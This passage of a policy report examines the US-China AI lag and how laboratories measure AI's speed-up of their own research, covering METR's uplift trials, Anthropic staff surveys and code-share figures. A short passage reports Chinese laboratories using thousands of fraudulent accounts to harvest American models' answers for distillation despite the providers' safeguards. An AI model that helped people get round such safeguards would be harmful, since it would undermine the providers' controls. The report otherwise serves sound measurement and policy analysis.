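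DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only two months, and the choice of tests explains much of the difference from CAISI's estimate. V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics competition, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 44% against 78% on a private CAISI test of porting software between programming languages. Private tests are harder to train for, and CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so its estimate deserves more weight.

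The Chinese company Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July renewed debate over how far the US leads China in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of building web interfaces. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. Mowshowitz estimated that it was at least four months and more likely six.

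Tests by the American and British governments favour the longer estimates, at least for cyber tasks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly worse at these tasks than the latest frontier models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, UK AISI had earlier put open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

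In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. A percentage gap is hard to convert into time, because the last few points on a test that the best models nearly complete can take months to gain. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that the lag could grow again, to nine months.

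These estimates compare released models, but research speed depends on the models a laboratory uses internally, which may be better. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and it says that Chinese laboratories are also starting to keep their best models to themselves. The lag in research tools could therefore be longer or shorter than the lag between released models.

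### What sets the catch-up rate

In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese AI capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The homegrown part comes from China's own chips, talent and data. The rest comes from distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research. They ask how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American companies slowed for safety. Copying would slow too, because there would be less to copy, but homegrown progress would continue.

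Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is the channel with the most public evidence. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories use thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and found organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways.

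The most useful evidence comes from attempts to stop distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.AI, also called Zhipu, planned to release a model of about 3 trillion parameters in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. It cites two anonymous sources for the delay, but only one of them for the reason. Z.AI released a smaller model that month, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size. The safeguards seem to lower φ, but a delay to one model is not enough to estimate by how much.

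The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of American models they distil, just as AI may start to accelerate research (CNAS (2026)). Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that distillation is a widely accepted industry technique. That is relevant to whether distillation is legitimate, but it doesn't change how fast distillation helps Chinese developers catch up.

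Theft of model weights would close the gap in one step, so an annual rate describes it poorly. A rival that stole the leader's best model once a year would never be more than a year's progress behind, however large v was. Theft of research methods would be more like a steady leak. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a Senate committee that Washington had failed for some two decades to counter China's use of hacking to steal intellectual property. That is a reason to worry about AI secrets, but it is not an estimate of how fast they would leak.

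Publication spreads a method to everyone, including the leader, while open-weight release spreads the finished model. Because the leading American models are closed, open weights do more to keep other followers close to the best Chinese laboratory than to bring that laboratory closer to the Americans. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on its index, or about seven months of frontier progress at the average pace since late 2024. A country with no frontier laboratory is therefore only that far behind, provided it has the chips to run the models.

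Researchers who return to China take unwritten knowledge of American methods with them, while those who stay add to the American lead. Chinese-born researchers still play a critical role in American AI, according to a summary on the page for CSET's *US crackdown threat could shake out China’s ‘distillation’ AI copycats* (2026). Policies that drove them home could both raise φ and slow American research.

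Independent rediscovery depends on how many capable teams are looking. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American frontier companies against a changing group of dozens in China. The American lead has to hold against whichever Chinese company is fastest, and that may be one few people have heard of, as DeepSeek was before its breakthrough in early 2025. Delaying one Chinese company slows China's catch-up only if no other company takes its place.

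The leader's own sales also affect v. If an American company sells its best research model worldwide, a Chinese laboratory that gets access gains some of the same speed, which lowers v. Keeping the model for internal use for six months would raise v, but the company would forgo six months' revenue from it.

### Why chips count for more when AI does the research

While people do the research, a country can partly make up for scarce chips with good researchers, and Anthropic describes China's as world-class. In the formula for research effort, E = L^a × C^(1−a), L is research labor and C is computing power. If a is 0.7 and two countries have equally good staff, a country with eleven times as many chips, a ratio that Anthropic cites for a future with tighter controls, gets about twice the research effort (11^0.3 ≈ 2.05).

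Once AI does all the research labour, the researchers run on chips too. If both countries' software is equally efficient, a country with eleven times as many chips as its rival can run eleven times as many AI researchers and has eleven times the computing power for experiments. The exponents now add up to 1, so the country gets eleven times the research effort. Its rival's human researchers may be as good as before, but they no longer compensate for having fewer chips.

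Under partial automation, the advantage lies between these extremes. It also depends on how each country divides its chips. If three American laboratories split the country's chips equally, each would have less than four times as many as a Chinese project that pooled China's entire supply. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers, although those customers help pay for more chips.

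Access to American chips also affects how quickly a rival can catch up. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, roughly a third of its computing power. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad, according to sources cited by The Business Times. Even distillation requires a minimum amount of computing power, as Anthropic notes, so chip controls can make copying harder too.

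### A closing window or a long period of adoption

Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington has closed the loopholes in its controls and curbed distillation. American models lead by 12 to 24 months and the gap is growing, so Chinese laboratories do not match the breakthroughs of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gets more out of them by adopting them quickly at home and selling cheap data centres abroad.

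Anthropic gives no estimate of v or φ, and the lead in its first scenario could reach that size without reinforcing itself. In the earlier example with a stable seven-month gap, φ exceeded v by 0.5. If controls halved that difference, the gap would grow towards 14 months, reaching about ten after two years. This weakens the case for waiting for a trigger, because controls would begin to widen the lead as soon as they took effect.

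Anthropic ranks model capability above adoption, global sales and political stability, but concedes that China could make up for less capable models by adopting AI faster. Several analysts think Beijing is trying to do this. Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for sectors such as manufacturing and health care, rather than AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any task a person can). *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, contrasts the American bet on computing power with China's strategy of using open models to strengthen its industry. If the feedback Sytsma describes, in which using a technology helps improve it, is strong, that strategy could eventually improve Chinese models as well.

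Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, argues that AI adoption will be slow everywhere. His research covers more than ten general-purpose technologies, including electricity, which took decades to transform armed forces and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. His ChinAI essay also disputes that China is the better adopter, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI takes a decade or more to change national power, he argues, the downsides of chip controls matter more, because China has time to develop its own chips and a supply chain that future controls cannot reach.

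The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which they expect to take decades because organisations and institutions change slowly. On this view, a lead at the frontier can matter less than a lead in adoption. A country 14 months behind in models but two years quicker to adopt them would put equivalent AI to work ten months earlier. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* offers a broader framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose geopolitical power and influence as AGI develops.

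AI laboratories may adopt new models quickly even if the wider economy does not, because their staff build the tools and can start using a new model the day it is ready. Ding's history is therefore better evidence of what a lead is worth than of whether it will grow. He does give one example from AI development, in which three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing code by hand and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, but this was a single early experiment.

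Some uses of AI also need little adoption. A small team with a good enough model can search for weaknesses in a rival's software without waiting for factories or ministries to reorganise. Anthropic cites this as a reason for urgency. Ding replies that Mythos also found many of Mozilla's systems relatively well protected, and doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

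## Studies of how much AI speeds up researchers

An uplift study compares what people get done with AI to what they would have got done without it. Because researchers cannot observe both at once, they have to take AI away from people for some of their work or ask them to imagine working without it. Both have become harder as AI has spread.

### From time saved to faster progress

People often confuse four quantities. The first is time saved on a task. If AI cuts a coding job from four hours to one, the job goes four times as fast. The value of the output is what the finished work is worth to the project. It can rise much less than the speed, because people with a fast tool take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's useful output across all their work, including the thinking and discussion that AI may not speed up. Overall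 speedup is the effect on the pace of AI progress, and it also depends on computing power.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives formulas that connect these quantities. Suppose a researcher used to spend half their time coding, and AI makes coding four times as fast. If extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, uplift is 4^0.5, or 2. If every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, uplift is only 1.6. To convert uplift into overall speedup, Kwa uses an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute an exponent of 0.45. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2 makes progress 2^0.55, or about 1.5, times as fast.

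In this example, a fourfold gain on coding tasks raises the pace of progress by only about half. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5, or 8 if labour's exponent is only one-third, the figure that Ho and Whitfill use. Kwa presents the modelling as a personal opinion that some METR colleagues dispute.

### METR's 2025 trial

In the first half of 2025, METR ran the best-known uplift study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had 1.1 million lines of code.

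Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether generative AI was allowed or forbidden for each task. When it was allowed, programmers could use any AI tool they liked, or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They typically recorded their screens, then reported how long each task had taken, including any changes a reviewer asked for. Together they completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average.

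Earlier field studies counted lines of code or proposed changes, and found that AI raised output by 14% to 51%. But AI can raise those counts without getting more work done, for example by writing wordier code. METR avoided this problem by defining the tasks before random assignment and measuring how long they took.

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The slowdown was calculated from times the programmers reported, so people can log their hours task by task and still misjudge how AI affected their speed.

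Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed. According to Anthropic's (2025) summary of the findings, AI did worse in large, complex projects and where the work needed unwritten knowledge. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before the trial, although METR trained them in it. The trial didn't test AI research, and its tools are now far out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI's effect in a laboratory today. The programmers' misjudgement of that effect is more relevant, because surveys of laboratory staff depend on the same kind of impression.

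### Why METR could not repeat it

METR started a second trial in August 2025, using newer AI tools and recruiting 47 new programmers alongside ten from the original trial. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The trial covered more than 800 tasks, but neither group's result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect.

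METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

In a hypothetical example, a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, so all ten take 74 hours instead of 100, a saving of 26%. If the programmer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the remaining eight take 72 hours instead of 80, and the measured saving falls to 10%. Random assignment can't correct this bias, because the two tasks are missing from both the AI group and the group without AI.

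After the coin flip, some programmers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, so they struggled to say how long any one task had taken. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people who would have worked without AI for $150.

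METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its figures. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states more firmly that the data suggest newer models "cause material acceleration". This is plausible, but it rests partly on conversations with participants, and the first trial gave good reason to distrust participants' beliefs about their own speed. Programmers who refuse to work without AI certainly value it, but that could be for its speed or its comfort. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

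This design also gets less reliable as AI improves. The more AI helps, the fewer people will agree to work without it, and the longer METR has to pay those who do to finish each task. The trial is therefore least informative when uplift is high, which is what a government would most want to detect.

### Speed and value in METR's 2026 survey

METR next surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026, and published the results in May. It asked separately about speed, meaning how long tasks would have taken without AI, and about value. The value questions included how many months respondents would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

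The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. METR explains the gap with the example of a worker who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Measured in time, the week looks 3.9 times as productive (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30). But if the website wasn't worth building by hand, it may add very little value.

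On one question about value, respondents estimated their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The first figure is a reason for caution about the others, because March 2025 fell in the middle of METR's first trial, in which programmers also thought they were faster but were actually slower. The survey covered different people doing different work, so they may really have gained, but their answers alone can't confirm it.

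The sample is also weak. METR found respondents through GitHub, a code-sharing site, as well as academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Seven respondents reported at least tenfold gains on two or more value questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects that knowing about the 2025 trial made them more realistic, but acknowledges that they may have overcorrected.

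### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic has asked its employees similar questions several times. The table converts their answers to multiples, so a 100% gain appears as 2x.

| Survey | Who answered | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, looking back a year | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.2 times (average) |
| August 2025 | The same 132 | 1.5 times (average) |
| February 2026 risk report | 16 technical staff | 2 times (median), ranging from 1.3 to 8 |
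| March 2026 | 130 research staff | About 4 times (median) |

The figures rise steeply, but they don't form a single trend, because the people, the questions and the models all changed between surveys. In August 2025, employees also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have happened. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys count the hours this extra work would have taken by hand, which would inflate the gain. In March 2026, Anthropic tried to exclude this effect. According to its *When AI builds itself*, staff compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

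The median answer was still about 4 times. Anthropic expects the true figure to be "somewhat lower", partly because respondents may not have thought hard about the question and partly because of METR's findings on overestimation. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI assistance if its technical staff could do four hours' work in every hour. That would be an enormous gain, and it's doubtful that most respondents had such a demanding standard in mind.

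The company's own statements also suggest a lower figure. In April 2026, in a passage Kwa quotes, Anthropic described the acceleration from AI as "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. With Greenblatt's exponents, an uplift of 4 would make progress about 2.1 times as fast. If Anthropic's description is right, either the staff overestimated the uplift or labour matters less than Greenblatt thinks.

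A correction based on METR's first trial would reconcile them. The programmers in that trial believed their tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI when they took 1.19 times as long, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the staff's answer by 1.5 gives an uplift of 2.7 and an overall speedup of about 1.7. There is no strong reason to think that Anthropic's researchers would err by the same factor as 16 programmers using tools from early 2025, a year earlier. But if a government had set a trigger at a doubling of the pace, the choice of correction would have determined whether the trigger was met.

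### METR's criticism of the risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, because Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was far from able to automate all the work. The model had reached or neared the top of most of the company's automated tests, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether three months of improvements to the surrounding software and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the employees thought this was more likely than not.

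METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this result provided little evidence about the risk. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have had to give the same answer. Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these exchanges but received only summaries of them. It also thought the wording might have nudged staff towards low answers, since one table was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

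One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR flagged this as a significant issue in its original review. It then wrote an updated version, expecting Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and add that the tooling improvements in the question were "modest". METR also asked for more respondents, neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1%". Anthropic's March poll had far more respondents, but the company ran it before METR finished the review, so it wasn't a response to the criticism.

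METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

Its most important objection for a trigger is to the question employees were asked, because a model that cannot replace a researcher may still greatly accelerate research. If AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, every employee could truthfully answer that it had not automated the job, even as progress sped up sharply.

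### Uplift as a trigger

Surveys are cheap and quick enough for a laboratory to run one every month, which is useful because the latest published answers date from spring 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei describes. But surveys can err in either direction, so a government can't correct them by reducing every reported gain by the same proportion. METR's programmers overestimated their gains, while the wording of the risk-report survey may have led staff to understate what the model could do.

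Tying policy to the answers would create new biases. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, and its employees would know that a high figure made those controls more likely. They would also know that it could lead to stricter safety requirements for their own company. The first incentive favors high answers and the second favors low ones, and an outsider could not tell which had the larger effect.

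Even a perfect measure of uplift wouldn't show whether the gain compounds, because the two hypothetical laboratories described earlier could report the same figure. Growth in uplift from one model to the next is more informative. In METR's survey, the reported gain in value rose from 1.3 times to 2 times in a year. If the best models gained 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index that year, in line with their recent average, the multiplier grew by about 3% per point.

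That is well below the 7% to 15% a point that the loop would need to sustain itself in Cunningham and colleagues' model, and below the 9% implied by Anthropic staff's answers. Most of METR's respondents don't work at frontier laboratories, where people use AI more heavily and get new models sooner, so the 3% can't establish whether the loop could sustain itself there. But the same calculation using reliable figures from inside a laboratory would give direct evidence about compounding, which a single uplift figure does not.

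### What a better study would do

METR has proposed several fixes to its methods. It could run shorter, more intensive trials at higher pay, or assign each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, so that participants can't pick which tasks to submit. Assigning by person would make it even harder to recruit people who refuse to work without AI, and would require more participants to detect the same effect. For surveys, METR recommends asking managers, who may judge a team's output more soberly than its members do. It also suggests asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a month, then actually taking it away from some of them, so that the answer has consequences.

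A laboratory could avoid the refusal problem by never taking AI away. When a new model is ready for internal use, the laboratory could give it to a random half of its research teams and leave the others with the previous model for several weeks. This would measure what the new model adds, which is needed to judge compounding. Alternatively, the laboratory could randomly vary how much each team may spend on running AI agents. Assigning whole teams would limit leakage between colleagues who share code and results, but a laboratory may have too few teams to detect a small effect.

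The study would also need a better measure of output than hours or lines of code. Reviewers who didn't know which model a team had used could rate its findings, or the company could measure how much computing power the team's improvements saved in training. Each team would need a fixed allowance of computing power for experiments. Otherwise, teams with the better model might claim more chips and make their gains by leaving fewer for everyone else.

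Also assigning compute budgets at random, as Ho and Whitfill propose, would show how well AI labour can replace experiments. If teams with larger AI budgets improved only when they also got more chips, compute would be the bottleneck, and a high uplift figure would be much weaker evidence of faster progress. The main obstacle is that half the teams would have to work for weeks without the laboratory's best model, which a company only months ahead of its rivals might refuse to accept.

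## AI's share of laboratory code

A laboratory can count the code that AI writes without asking anyone to work without AI or imagine doing so. The figure is easy to produce and company leaders quote it often, so it is one of the few signs of AI research automation that outsiders have been able to follow for more than a year.

### The published figures

Google has the longest public series of figures, set out in The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*. Anthropic published its share in June 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* reports the best figure for OpenAI, an estimate by its president, Greg Brockman, who added that "it's hard to know what percent is not" written by AI.

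| Company | Date | AI's share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | 25% | New code that AI generates and developers then review |
| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | The same |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | The same |
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Lines merged into the company's codebase |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | The same |
| OpenAI | Spring 2026 | About 80% | "The company's code", without further definition |

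Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, when output per person was flat. The company describes the baseline inconsistently and in one place includes 2025, when output had already started to rise.

Newer figures are scarce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that researchers are writing more code but doesn't give AI's share of it, and warns that figures on the amount of code are easy to gather but hard to interpret. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the percentage of code written by AI was no longer relevant at Google and that the company now tracks productivity and quality. The latest shares therefore also predate the acceleration that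 Amodei describes.

### What "merged" and "written by AI" mean

Programmers usually propose a code change as a pull request and merge it into the shared codebase once it passes review. Anthropic measures the percentage of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. This measure excludes experimental code and scripts that are run once and discarded. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more when these are included.

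The choice of definition caused a dispute in 2025. In March, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later he told an interviewer that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote only about 50% of merged lines across the company, and that the share came close to 90% only if all even slightly useful code was counted, including one-off scripts. A trigger set at 75% would have fired under this broader definition but not if it counted only merged lines.

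Even with a fixed definition, someone has to decide who wrote each line. Anthropic says that its system misses some of Claude's lines, and that the code not credited to Claude includes some that other software generated. Its two figures imply that these errors are large. If engineers merge eight times as much code as before and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times as much as they used to merge in total. Engineers are unlikely to write more code by hand now than they did before AI. If they write a quarter as much by hand as they used to, hand-written code is about 3% of the total.

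Other published percentages measure different things. OpenAI reports that its average engineer generates 99% of output tokens, the units of text a model produces, with its coding agent Codex instead of ChatGPT. That figure measures which AI product engineers use, not how much code they write themselves. In a survey by the software company Sonar, technology professionals estimated that AI "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Sonar's definition is broader than Google's, and its 1,149 respondents came from across the industry.

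The share also doesn't show how much the programmer decided. A line counts the same whether a person specified the function and AI filled it in, or an agent chose the whole approach. Pichai described Google's work in April 2026 as "truly agentic", with engineers supervising teams of agents instead of prompting for completions (Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026)). The rise in Google's share from 25% to 75% therefore understates how much the work changed.

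### Why the share is a weak threshold

AI's share of a laboratory's code can't exceed 100%, so it levels off as automation advances. If people kept writing the same amount of code by hand while AI wrote more and more, AI's share would barely rise once it neared 100%.

| AI's share of code | Total code, compared with the hand-written amount |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
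| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

If the amount of human-written code stays fixed, a rise in AI's share from 50% to 55% increases total code by 11%, while a rise from 90% to 95% doubles it. Misattributing a few per cent of lines therefore matters little when AI's share is near 50%, but can hide a doubling of total code when it is near 90%.

At Anthropic, AI's share of code was already high before code per person grew most. In the last quarter of 2025, code per person was 2.5 times the baseline, and Kwa notes that AI was writing most of it by then. It reached 5.8 times the baseline in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. A trigger set at 50% would have fired before most of this increase, while one set at 90% of merged lines might still not have fired by May 2026.

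The share doesn't measure the value of the code either. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes are useful to customers, but each line of them adds as much to the share as a line that improves the next model. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that even a share of 90% would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write code of very low value. Redwood still considered the share of merged lines worth tracking, since it has some predictive value and is easier to measure than the speedup.

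A high share is also good publicity for a company that sells coding tools. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Anthropic published its figures a week after confidentially filing for a stock market listing, and that some observers suspected an attempt to stir up hype. The published definition makes the figure more credible than Amodei's remark in the interview, but nobody outside the company can check the count.

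### From eight times the code to faster research

Code output per person has no ceiling, so it can keep rising after AI's share of code has levelled off. In July 2026, Kwa used Anthropic's eightfold figure to estimate researcher uplift. In the simplest version, if code output rises by a factor M and AI does nothing for other work, uplift is M^β, where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median answer from people Kwa asked. Eight times the code then gives 8^0.5, or 2.83 times the research output.

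With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on labour, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast. Doubling the pace, which is Anthropic's threshold, would require the uplift of about 3.5 worked out earlier, or about twelve times the original code output. Kwa estimates that doubling the pace would also require AI to do more than 90% of the coding. A code-share threshold meant to indicate a doubled pace would therefore be above 90%, where attribution is least reliable.

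These speedups exclude growth in computing power. If a laboratory's compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, progress would be 5.1 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, although AI labour alone would have only just doubled its speed. A rule based on AI's contribution might not be triggered during most of that acceleration.

Kwa then drops the assumption that code can partly stand in for other work at a fixed rate. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now describes how easily code replaces thinking, discussion and other research work, not how easily labour replaces compute. If g is the factor by which AI raises the code a researcher produces per hour, and researchers divide their time as productively as they can, then:

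U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Anthropic's figure fixes M at 8. For each value of σ, the two equations give the hourly gain and the uplift that fit it.

| σ | Code per hour, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
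| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers soon have enough of it and turn to other work. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if coding became extremely fast, and the time this saves raises their output elsewhere. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller gain in code per hour explains the same increase.

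The eightfold figure is also evidence against the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which every unit of code needs a fixed amount of other work. With such a bottleneck, even instant coding would only double the time available for that other work, so researchers would have had no reason to produce more than twice as much code.

This stability is partly luck, because the two effects cancel almost exactly when output has risen by a factor of about 7.4 (e²). If Anthropic's output doubled again to 16 times the baseline, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.2 and an overall speedup of 1.9 with σ at 0.5, and an uplift of 5.0 and an overall speedup of 2.4 with σ at 2. Whether the pace had doubled would then depend on σ.

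A laboratory could narrow this down by recording how researchers spend their time, because coding would take up about 10% of it in the first case and 90% in the second. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track researcher time, among other measures. They argue that no single metric follows automation perfectly, but that several together can make up for each other's weaknesses.

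The estimate depends much more on β. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, eight times the code gives an uplift of 1.87 and an overall speedup of 1.4. At 70%, the uplift is 4.29 and the speedup is 2.2. Kwa is very uncertain about β but uses 50% throughout. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how its researchers divided their time in 2024.

### Wordier and less valuable code

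Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa examines several ways new lines of code may be worth less than old ones.

AI may speed up low-stakes coding much more than high-stakes coding. In one version of the model, Kwa assumes, for example, that AI makes low-stakes coding 23 times as fast but high-stakes coding only 2.8 times as fast. Uplift then falls to between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much of the coding time before AI went to low-stakes work.

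AI may also use more lines to do the same job. METR's 2025 trial offers some evidence from ten programmers who merged code both with and without AI. Their changes were an estimated 1.83 times as long when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase. With the split between low and high stakes, this adjustment lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

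Kwa doubts that wordier code explains more than about a factor of two in the increase. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones, so the later rise to eight times must mostly have another cause. Kwa also points out, however, that researchers who produce this much code may no longer have time to read it, which could let it bloat further. A laboratory could test this with little effort by taking samples of old and new code and cutting each to the fewest lines that still do the same job.

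Some new code was hardly needed. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and code that completely reworks a project's statistics for a single check. People may write such code because it is fun, whereas in the model they do only what most helps research. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code.

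| Assumption | Researcher uplift | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Eight times the code, all of equal value | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| The same, and AI makes other work 1.3 times as productive | 3.22 | 1.90 |
| AI speeds up high-stakes code less | 2.33 to 2.66 | 1.59 to 1.71 |
| The same, and AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 1.84 to 2.08 | 1.40 to 1.50 |
| Rush's 2.5 times as much real code | 1.58 | 1.29 |

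Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, which gives a speedup of about 1.7. That is close to the earlier figure from correcting Anthropic's staff survey for overconfidence, but both corrections are rough and the agreement may be a coincidence. Every row in the table shows a speedup of less than 2. These speedups use Greenblatt's exponent for labour. If the exponent were only one-third, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, even the first row would give a speedup of just 1.4.

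### Evidence from outside the laboratories

Epoch AI independently checked the output of OpenAI's engineers using the public code of Codex. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged change without AI, then added up the estimates by day for each of 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours of estimated work without AI on 8% of their working days, up from about 1% in the second half of 2025.

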